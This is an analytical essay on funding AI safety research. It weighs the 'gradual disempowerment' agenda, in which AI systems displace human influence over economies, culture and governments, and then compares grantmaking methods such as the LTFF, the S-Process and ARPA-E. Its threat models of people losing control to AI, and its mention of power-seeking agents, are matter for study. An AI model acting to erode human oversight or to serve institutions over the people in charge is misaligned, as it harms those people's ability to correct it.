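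In the economy, companies that let AI make decisions may outcompete those that don't. Wages would then fall, and as people had less to spend, businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. In culture, serious harm to an idea's followers used to limit its spread, but AI systems could keep such an idea spreading without human followers. Governments currently need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and equipped with automated police would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and protesters would be less able to threaten it.

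Each change could make the others worse, for example if companies used their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. They consider a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe even if people survive it.

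This is an argument that a danger exists. It doesn't show that research on the danger will reduce it, which is what a funder needs to know. Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response, and Dafoe's model suggests a fifth, field-building. The early signs in the table are what one could reasonably expect from work that began in January 2025, not the team's own predictions.

| Pathway | How it would lower the risk | Early sign by late 2026 | What might happen anyway | How it could do harm |
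|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | Officials notice a decline while they can still reverse it | A measure that researchers have applied to real data | Statisticians already track workers' share of income | A poor measure gives false reassurance |
| Limit AI's influence | Laws keep people in charge of critical decisions and tax AI revenue | Officials consider a specific proposal | Workers demand similar laws to protect their jobs | Governments come to depend on AI revenue |
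| Strengthen human influence | AI delegates represent people's interests, and laws stay understandable | A trial in which delegates follow people's wishes | Companies sell assistants that do much of this | People rely on delegates and stop forming their own views |
| Align whole systems | A theory explains how institutions can serve people they no longer need | A precise problem that other researchers can work on | Economists and political scientists study related questions | The theory encourages people to hand over more decisions |
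| Build a field | Experts are ready when a government has to decide | Researchers in other fields take up the idea | Earlier warnings attract the same people | Researchers neglect the risk of a sudden AI takeover |

### Evidence up to late 2026

The field-building pathway has the clearest early sign. By October 2026, researchers had applied the idea to taxation, culture, military AI and the mathematics of advice. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a speculative government around 2049 in which elections continue but algorithms make the real decisions. If nobody had taken up the idea, the pathway would have failed a hoop test. But these papers don't show that anyone is better prepared to advise a government.

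The counterfactual is also uncertain. Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019, and in 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that competition could lead people to hand control to AI gradually. Without the 2025 paper, some of the later researchers might have built on those warnings instead.

The early sign for the measurement pathway has partly appeared. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in people's real use of AI assistants and connects them to the larger scenario. It argues that before people compete directly with AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, important economic and cultural work could drift away from those values while people still do some of it. This gives researchers something to study now, but the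 link between individual conversations and the direction of a whole economy is still argued rather than measured.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an exact index for one person who takes advice from an AI:

disempowerment = value the person could have achieved alone − value they can now expect

Both values use the person's original goals. Someone who could have achieved 70 points alone but can now expect only 60 has a score of 10. The definition is clear, but the model leaves out cases where the AI changes what the person wants. Much of the argument about culture concerns those cases.

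Kulveit and colleagues also proposed tracking labour's share of the economy, which they reported had stayed around 60% in the United States for over a century. A fall in this share would fit the theory but be only weak evidence for it, because profits can also rise faster than pay for reasons unrelated to AI replacing workers.

The team's proposal to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital would help distinguish these explanations. Even a fall that AI had clearly caused would be evidence of the danger, not that the research was helping.

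For limits on AI, the evidence consists of proposals. *Position* (2026) recommends a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and gives gradual disempowerment as its third reason. The proposal might well have appeared without that reason, since there were others. *Memetic Capture* (2026) offers a policy framework for protecting culture. A proposal from researchers is an asset in Dafoe's sense, but the pathway needs a government to use it.

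The token tax also shows how a remedy could do harm. *Position* compares a government that lives on AI revenue to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil money and so has less need of its citizens' support. A token tax is itself AI revenue, so unless the money goes to citizens in a way that gives them power over the government, the tax could create the dependence it is supposed to prevent. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that protecting people's economic position through the state can make them more dependent on it.

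*Position* also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries better illustrate relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed.

The other two pathways have produced fewer results. The formal work on advice could help people design AI delegates, but it does not test one. On aligning whole systems, Kulveit and colleagues admitted in 2025 that they lacked a compelling picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people kept real influence. In Mayne's terms, the agenda has had a direct influence on other researchers, but there is not yet good evidence of an indirect influence on governments or companies.

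### Is the idea too vague?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is sympathetic to the idea of gradual disempowerment but concludes that the idea still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military systems alone. Without one, researchers might not detect the loss of control until after it had happened.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes some progress by separating two conditions: that people have little influence, which it represents on a scale from 0 to 1, and that they have permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. Researchers could try to measure the first today, while the second is a forecast. The scale still depends on judgements about which kinds of influence matter, and a single number can hide that a few people have nearly all of it.

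In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accepts that these scenarios add a valuable social dimension to the study of AI risk, but thinks they use social science superficially. In his view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse and omit feedback that would slow it down. People who fear losing their jobs or their influence may organise, other groups may organise against them, and countries may go in different directions. The result could be conflict or a sudden reversal instead of a steady decline.

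Kulveit and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. They discuss whether governments, markets and culture will keep each other in check, and argue that attempts to use one to restrain another can backfire. So Jedlička goes too far in suggesting that they ignored resistance. But they did not estimate how strong that resistance would be compared with the pressure to adopt AI, and their conclusion depends on that comparison.

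Online critics said the story left out steps. One asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop politicians from winning elections by opposing projects that left people hungry. Another argued that the people who run organisations would never knowingly put an AI in charge, and would have AI representatives to protect their interests. One of the paper's authors replied that formal power does not always remain real power, as in Britain, where much of government is carried out in the name of a king who does not control it. The team also assumes that an institution's AI will serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge.

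The example of the king shows that formal power can become empty, but the king's power passed to other people over centuries, so the example doesn't explain how humans in general would lose power to AI. The assumption about whom an AI will serve is more useful because researchers can investigate it. They could give a company's AI agent an option that would help the company grow but hurt its owners, and see whether the agent takes it.

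It is still unclear how much aligned AI representatives would help. A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* noted that the team disagreed with this solution, but found it hard to tell why. The team might expect that many people would never get a representative, or might think the problem would remain even if everyone had one. The difference should matter to a funder, because the first problem calls for wider access and the second for new institutions.

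*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, so a well-aligned AI might make better decisions and even increase their effective control. It also suggests that society may be able to deal with these problems as they emerge, whereas a sudden takeover could leave no time to respond. If so, the research is less urgent. The 2025 paper, however, argues that the process could damage the mechanisms people use to correct mistakes, and that the harm might be hard to recognise. Both arguments make measurement more important, because waiting is reasonable only if somebody will notice when action is needed.

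The team wrote that nobody had "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and it expected limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. This is a reason to doubt any large estimate of the agenda's benefits, but also a reason for somebody to work on the problem.

### When one pathway fails

A funder can combine these judgements by estimating the chance that each pathway works and would not have worked without the agenda. The figures below are invented. The size of each success is the percentage-point reduction in existential risk.

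| Pathway | Chance it works because of the agenda | Reduction if it works | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | 10% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Limit AI's influence | 4% | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| Strengthen human influence | 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Align whole systems | 1% | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Build a field | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

These add up to 0.032 points. Suppose the possible harms offset 0.004 points, leaving 0.028, and the same money spent on another project would lower the risk by 0.020 points. The agenda is then the better choice, but it might not be if one pathway failed.

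| What goes wrong | Expected reduction left | Compared with the other project (0.020) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.028 | Better |
| Nobody finds a useful theory for whole systems | 0.024 | Better |
| Governments ignore every proposed limit | 0.020 | Equal |
| Nobody finds a usable measure, but the other pathways can do without one | 0.018 | Slightly worse |
| Nobody finds a usable measure, and the second and third pathways need one | 0.005 | Much worse |

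The last two rows start from the same failure but differ on whether governments could set sensible limits, and designers could build trustworthy delegates, without a way to measure human influence. The funder should investigate that question before arguing about exactly how likely any one pathway is. Whole-system theory has the largest potential benefit, but its failure would not change the decision.

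### Could any result count against it?

An account with five pathways can still be testable, but its supporters could treat opposite results as equally strong evidence for it. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that a thriving economy might mask people's loss of influence, while in their more extreme scenario people can't afford necessities. The theory is compatible with both wealth and poverty, so living standards alone can't test it.

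A better test would specify what should decline and by when. For example, the team could predict that within ten years of AI doing most of the office work in a country, ordinary people's share of consumption will shrink and their votes will have less effect on policy. If neither happened, the theory would be wrong or much too strong.

Existing rentier states allow an earlier test of the theory. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can receive large oil revenues without abandoning its citizens. If strong democratic institutions explain this, the theory should predict that countries with weaker institutions will lose more as AI replaces workers.

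Rival versions of the theory can also make different predictions. *Memetic Capture* treats culture as where disempowerment begins, while the 2025 paper describes several systems that can go wrong independently and then reinforce each other. If people lost economic and political influence before AI had much effect on their values, that would count against the first version but not the second.

Tests of the research's impact should be separate from tests of the danger. Supporters may credit the agenda if governments act and treat inaction as proof that more research is necessary. In a testable account, supporters name the people who should use the work, set a deadline for that use, and state how much a funder should lower expectations if the deadline is missed. They can add a new pathway to impact later, but it shouldn't offset the failure of an old one without new evidence.

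For the measurement pathway, a team could ask two groups of researchers to rank the same ten institutions by how much influence people have over each one. If the groups still can't produce similar rankings by the end of 2028, the team would consider the pathway a failure. Using the invented figures above, the funder would then subtract 0.010 points, plus the value of any other pathway that needed the measure.

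## Funding research without a simple story

A funder can subtract the value of a failed pathway to impact only if someone has already listed the pathways. For much early or theoretical research, nobody can list them convincingly, but the funder still has to decide whether to support the work. It can judge the researcher instead of the explanation of impact, look at how reviewers disagree, ask several people to compare projects, or spread its money across projects and stop funding those that disappoint.

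### Backing the researcher

In early 2019 Alex Turner, a computer science doctoral student who supported himself by teaching, asked the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for more time on alignment research. The fund gave him $30,000, one of 21 grants totaling $875,150 in its *April 2019* (2019) announcement.

Turner worked on impact measures, which are equations for how much an AI agent changes its surroundings. A developer could use one to penalise large changes, so that an agent told to make as many paperclips as possible would stop after a few thousand. Turner's version penalised an agent for changing its own ability to achieve other goals.

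Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, thought work on impact measures "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment. Several other researchers had told him the same. But Habryka admired how Turner worked. Turner had read and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, started on open problems before finishing the usual background reading, and asked for criticism early. He had quickly produced something new and had recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of this process, not of the research direction.

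Habryka would not have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one, because of Turner's visible good habits alone. Other researchers Habryka trusted were excited about impact measures, and Habryka admitted to having spent too little time on the field to put much weight on a personal view of it. With Turner's habits and the specialists' opinions as the basis for the grant, nobody had to explain how an impact measure would prevent a catastrophe.

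Turner responded by asking people to explain their pessimism. Writing as TurnTrout, he quoted Habryka's doubts, promised not to argue back, and spent five minutes listing reasons of his own. A working impact measure might not help anyone give an AI the right goals. Companies in a hurry might drop a safeguard that slowed training. If people could build powerful AI but not align it, the first person to switch off the measure could cause a catastrophe. He also quoted Paul Christiano's worry that the world might go wrong gradually, in which case limiting each AI's impact would not address the problem. A grantmaker looking for evidence of good judgement could learn more from this list than from a confident impact story.

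Turner came to value the research mainly because defining how an agent affects what others can do gave him a way to define power mathematically. He could then study why agents with very different goals might all seek power. In 2021 he and his colleagues published theorems showing that, in a broad class of simplified environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. Habryka was right that Turner would do productive work, but its impact remains in doubt because the theorems describe ideal agents, not the networks that companies train.

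One grant cannot show whether backing researchers is a good policy. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) covers a larger group of the fund's grantees, using public information and mostly without contacting other people. Such a review can show whether grantees did what they proposed. To test the grantmakers' judgement, a reviewer would also have to follow rejected applicants.

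### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

One objection is that such judgements are informal and favour people grantmakers already know. The April 2019 round gives this some support. Alex Zhu, another of the fund's managers, recommended three $30,000 grants for independent theoretical research, partly because Zhu learned a lot about AI safety from every conversation with the applicants. One of the three had founded a software company with Zhu. The fund disclosed this and said that MIRI researchers would assess the work. Habryka, recommending a grant to a researcher who had just left another organisation in the field, argued that a similarly skilled outsider would need a few years to show they were trustworthy.

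Each of these reasons is sensible. A grantmaker learns far more from working with someone for two years than from reading their application. But an equally able stranger can't offer that evidence, and a grantmaker who turns the stranger down never finds out what they would have done with the grant.

One critic of AI safety funders had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in the United States, where judges used written scoring schemes. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged. The critic thought AI safety funders should also score applications, and should be free to overrule the total if they explained why. Otherwise, grantmakers may fund what appeals to them without noticing. The critic had also led an AI policy group and resented how funders had judged it, which is a reason for some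 caution. Several funders do publish criteria, though without points.

A scoring scheme could reward research without a simple story by giving points for a new result, for seeking out criticism, and for a recommendation from a specialist with no ties to the applicant. Turner would probably have scored well, and applicants with no connection to the fund would have known what to send. But the scores would not have settled whether impact measures matter, and the scheme might have made the fund less candid, because managers who must justify a score are tempted, like applicants, to write whatever sounds best. Habryka wrote that some of the grants had arguments that were easier to defend publicly than the ones in the announcement, but he preferred to give the real reasons even where they were hard to follow.

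More expertise among fund managers also helps. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) appointed two managers with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy so that it could evaluate such grants more carefully. A manager who understands the research can rely less on friends' opinions of it.

### Letting one enthusiast decide

A committee that averages its members' scores will tend to reject research that only one member understands. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a procedure meant to avoid this, called the S-Process (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

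1. Each evaluator, or "recommender", estimates how much good successive amounts of money would do for each applicant. The first $50,000 might pay an essential salary, while the tenth might achieve very little.
2. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns to give out money. On each turn, a recommender's money goes wherever that person's estimates say it would do the most good.
3. The recommenders vote on which applications to discuss, talk them over, and revise their estimates.
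4. The funder estimates in a similar way how valuable it is to let each recommender allocate more.
5. The funder can make final adjustments once the recommenders have finished.

Suppose two recommenders have $100,000 each. The table shows invented values for each $100,000 given to a project, up to $200,000.

| Project | First recommender | Second recommender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
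| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A committee that used the average would give all $200,000 to B. If the recommenders take turns, A and C get $100,000 each and B gets nothing. An applicant therefore needs to convince one recommender thoroughly, and can do so with an explanation the others could not follow.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows the difference. Twelve recommenders worked in three groups, the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks, and recommended $34.33 million in total. About $29 million of this was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The Main Track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000. For PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, the Main Track recommended $12,000 and the Freedom Track $1,002,000.

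These gaps probably exaggerate the disagreement. The tracks had different priorities, and a recommender has less reason to give money to an organisation that somebody else is already funding. Tallinn would also pay most of the money for both organisations only if they raised matching donations elsewhere.

The 2025 round also included a simulated recommender, which used the average of everyone's estimates and allocated about a tenth of the money. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI. Without it, organisations that many people rate well but nobody rates very highly could lose out, as B does in the table.

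Relying on enthusiasts is risky because adding judges makes it more likely that one of them will be badly wrong. If each recommender has a 5% chance of wildly overrating a useless project, the chance that at least one does so is 26% with six recommenders and 46% with twelve. Such a mistake wastes money if the project is harmless, but it could be much worse if the project might speed up dangerous AI. Recommenders can publicly disendorse a recommendation, but that does not block it. At least two disendorsed a 2025 recommendation of $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company.

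The procedure also does not make recommenders independent of applicants. Nate Soares of MIRI was a recommender on the Main Track, although nearly all of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track. For its 2026 round, which it expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also guaranteed consideration only to applicants who had first won a smaller, faster Speculation Grant.

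### What ARPA-E's directors chose

Better evidence on disagreement comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research. Outside experts score every full proposal, but a programme director, usually a technical specialist on a three-year appointment, recommends which ones to fund. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared the directors' choices with the experts' scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015.

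The directors often overruled the reviewers. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had ranked proposals by average score. Scores still mattered, and an extra point out of five raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points. But among proposals with the same average, the directors favored those the reviewers disagreed about more. An increase of one point in the standard deviation of the scores raised the chance of selection by about 14 percentage points.

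When Goldstein and Kearney looked only at proposals with at least three reviews, the effect of disagreement was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of the highest score became stronger. A low score from another reviewer made no clear difference. So the directors seem to have looked for strong support from one reviewer more than for disagreement among reviewers. They also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative", even when the average score was the same.

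The projects that directors rescued from low average scores were about as likely as the others to produce a publication, a patent application or some commercial progress. This comparison is imprecise because there were so few projects. The rescued projects could have been anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to produce a publication. Projects with a very low score from at least one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. Nobody could observe the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down, and even the oldest projects were only six years old.

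This is decent evidence that an expert can overrule reviewers without an obvious loss in short-term results. It does not show that a funder should look for disagreement for its own sake. In the earlier experiment with AI safety researchers, two people who quickly rated the same proposals agreed barely more often than they would by chance. When reviewers agree that little, a wide spread of scores may mean only that some of them misread the proposal or that their tastes differ. A grantmaker should ask the champion what the other reviewers missed, and give the answer more weight if the champion knows the subject best.

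### Asking several judges to compare

The value of a research paper has no natural unit, but people may find it easier to say that one paper was ten times as valuable as another. Nuño Sempere, who researches forecasting and evaluation, has tested this twice.

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers to spend an hour or two comparing 15 research documents in pairs. Software turned each person's comparisons into a single scale. The results varied enormously between researchers, and individual researchers gave inconsistent answers when similar comparisons were presented in a different form. One researcher rated the most valuable document about 130,000 times as valuable as the least (5.1 orders of magnitude), while another put the difference at about four trillion times (12.6 orders of magnitude).

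The later experiment is more relevant to funders. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) recruited six researchers to judge nine grants, four years after Open Philanthropy had made them. The researchers estimated the difference each grant had made, compared with what would have happened without it. They first compared grants in pairs. Then they sorted the grants into categories, compared each grant with a reference grant, and compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour, and guessed again.

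The two methods often gave incompatible answers. Five researchers used both, producing 45 pairs of estimates, and in 19 of those pairs the researcher's two 90% confidence intervals did not overlap. Most researchers gave one grant a large share of the total value. One thought that a grant for Oxford research on the global politics of AI accounted for 71% of it. Many of the other grants looked close to worthless, and the researchers disagreed about whether some had done harm.

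The final estimates agreed better. After the discussion, all six intervals for the Oxford grant overlapped. But one ran from 0.1 to 1,000, on a scale where all the grants were meant to add up to about 100, and an interval that wide would overlap with almost anything. Another ran from −16 to 54, so that researcher was not sure the grant had been beneficial.

Sempere treats the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy, since discussion can spread knowledge but also creates social pressure. The participants were friends and colleagues of Sempere's, and all had received a briefing that contained some of Sempere's opinions. Sempere suggests having a separate group judge the same grants to check the estimates.

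The whole exercise took between 20 and 40 hours, or a few hours per grant, so it is practical for funders. It is good for finding grants that people disagree about but much less useful for deciding between them. For important decisions, Sempere recommends explicit models of the pathways to impact.

### One strong but fragile argument

Sempere gives an example of such a model for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the group behind the Oxford grant. It assumes a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then be the developer. If all of that happened, the centre's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

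Sempere reports a reduction in existential risk of 0.081 percentage points, but the numbers multiply to 0.162. A second version replaces each number with a range and reports 0.52 points, but those ranges give an average of about 0.052, so the decimal point seems to be misplaced. Readers can find these mistakes because Sempere wrote down every step. Nobody could check the 71% in the same way. Even so, a funder should put little trust in the output, because somebody who put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030 at 50% instead of 12% would get a result about four times as large.

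Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, described two ways of handling such arguments in 2014. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts the conclusion that follows. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives, works out what to do under each, and gives less weight to the more uncertain ones. This limits the influence of any single perspective, however large the benefit it implies. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was better for generating and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking was better for deciding what to do.

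A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the chain of guesses predicts a reduction of 0.162 points but could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Everything else the funder knows, such as the group's record and what similar grants have achieved, suggests 0.01 points and could be wrong by a factor of about three. If the errors are independent and each estimate's weight depends on its precision, then

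log(combined estimate) = 0.2 × log(chain) + 0.8 × log(other evidence)

The combined estimate is about 0.017 points. The chain predicted 16 times as much benefit as the other evidence, but it raises the estimate by only about 70%. If the chain had predicted ten times more, 1.62 points, the combined estimate would be 0.028. But if that larger prediction could be wrong by a factor of 100, the combined estimate would fall to about 0.013, so an argument that predicts a larger benefit can deserve less influence than one that predicts a smaller benefit.

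Open Philanthropy's first large decision about MIRI looks like cluster thinking. Taken alone, the argument that small mistakes in an AI's design could be catastrophic might have justified a very large grant. Open Philanthropy weighed it alongside poor reviews, sceptical advisers, MIRI's past contributions and the optimism of the adviser who had thought about the subject longest. It then gave MIRI $500,000.

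Cluster thinking can fail when the perspectives are not independent. Several advisers with the same training may all dismiss an unfamiliar idea, and a funder who counts their opinions as separate evidence would give too little weight to a correct argument. Early warnings about advanced AI depended on long chains of reasoning that most experts rejected. A small grant to test the weakest step is often a good response to an argument that would matter a great deal if it were true.

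### Does spreading the money help?

Hendrycks and Woodside argued that the field should support many approaches at once. They wrote that if it puts everything into the approach with the highest expected value and that approach fails, the whole system fails, which is why investors hold portfolios. Their example was the field's early concentration on reinforcement learning, which left few safety researchers working on other parts of deep learning. They also thought diversification would let researchers start work without first settling every argument about the future. They accepted that an individual researcher should usually specialise.

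One reader thought the comparison with investment was mistaken. Investors will give up some expected profit to reduce variance, the spread of possible results. Somebody who wants to make an existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible has no reason to make a similar trade. Suppose the risk is 10%. One project would certainly lower it to 9%, while another has an even chance of lowering it to 8% or doing nothing. The probability of catastrophe is 9% either way, so the project with the certain result is no better.

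The reader is right about variance, but spreading money can also raise the expected benefit. This happens when returns diminish, so that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Suppose that spending *x* million dollars on agenda A lowers the risk by 3√x hundredths of a percentage point, while the same amount spent on agenda B lowers it by 2√x. A is better at every level of spending. A funder with $13 million would get these results:

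| Money for A | Money for B | Total reduction (hundredths of a point) |
|---|---|---|
| $13 million | $0 | 10.8 |
| $9 million | $4 million | 13.0 |
| $6.5 million | $6.5 million | 12.7 |
| $0 | $13 million | 7.2 |

The best split is $9 million and $4 million, because at that point another dollar would achieve as much in one agenda as in the other. Even an equal split achieves more than giving everything to the better agenda.

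The conclusion changes if each extra dollar does more good than the last. If neither agenda does any good until it has received $10 million, splitting the money achieves nothing. The reader also raised this possibility, because an alignment method might reduce the risk only once it is fully developed, and a lone researcher in a new area usually gets less done than one with colleagues. The reader still thought a varied portfolio was probably worthwhile for what people would learn from it, but did not consider this obvious.

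Hendrycks and Woodside also had an argument that does not rely on variance. They expected factors such as technical quality, cost and safety culture to multiply one another's effects, so that a perfect technique is worth nothing if no company adopts it. This is a good reason for the field as a whole to work on several factors, but a much weaker reason for a single funder to do so. If other funders have already given one factor $20 million and another only $4 million, someone with another $1 million should give it all to the second, because this makes the field's portfolio more diverse even though it makes the funder's own less diverse.

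Funders can also use diversification as an excuse not to choose, since it could justify almost any grant, much as a claim to improve safety culture could. A funder who gives this reason should be able to say what the new project adds that existing projects lack, and roughly how quickly returns on the existing projects are diminishing.

### Paying in stages

Learning from a varied portfolio is valuable only if the funder acts on what it learns. Suppose an agenda would cost $3 million, has a 10% chance of being good, and would be worth $20 million to the funder if it is good. Paying for all of it at once has an expected value of 0.1 × $20 million − $3 million, which is an expected loss of $1 million.

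The funder could instead pay $0.5 million for a first stage and continue only if the results passed a test. Suppose a good agenda has an 80% chance of passing and a bad one 20%. The funder would then pay the remaining $2.5 million in 26% of cases, for an average total cost of $1.15 million. In 8% of all cases, the agenda would be good and the funder would complete it, for an average benefit of $1.6 million. Funding in stages would therefore turn an expected loss of $1 million into an expected gain of $0.45 million.

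ARPA-E manages its projects this way. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* describes how its managers can quickly end a project that fails to progress. In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that staff frequently modified projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong. Projects whose timelines or budgets staff had cut were less likely to produce short-term results. Staff may have correctly identified the weaker projects, or the cuts may have weakened them, and this comparison can't show which.

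Funding in stages works less well for theory, because early results are weaker evidence of whether it will succeed. If a good agenda in the example had only a 30% chance of passing the test, the funder would again expect a loss, of about $0.4 million. A funder who stopped paying whenever reviewers disliked a paper might have ended MIRI's work on logical uncertainty just before it led to logical induction. Long-term funding of people avoids this danger but lets more failures continue for years.

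A stopping rule for theoretical work should therefore depend on something a good project would probably achieve by the deadline. After 18 months, the funder could ask whether a researcher outside the team has used any of the definitions, or whether the team has answered the objection it called most serious at the start. Both sides should agree on the test before the first payment, because a team short of money can always find signs of progress later.

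Researchers also need enough financial security to report honestly that their agenda has failed. Habryka observed that people without savings who lose a position go into an emergency mode, in which short-term income matters more than learning from what went wrong. A funder could promise a few months' salary to any team that reports such a failure. In the example above, giving $50,000 to every project that stopped after the first stage would cost an average of $37,000, a small part of the expected gain.
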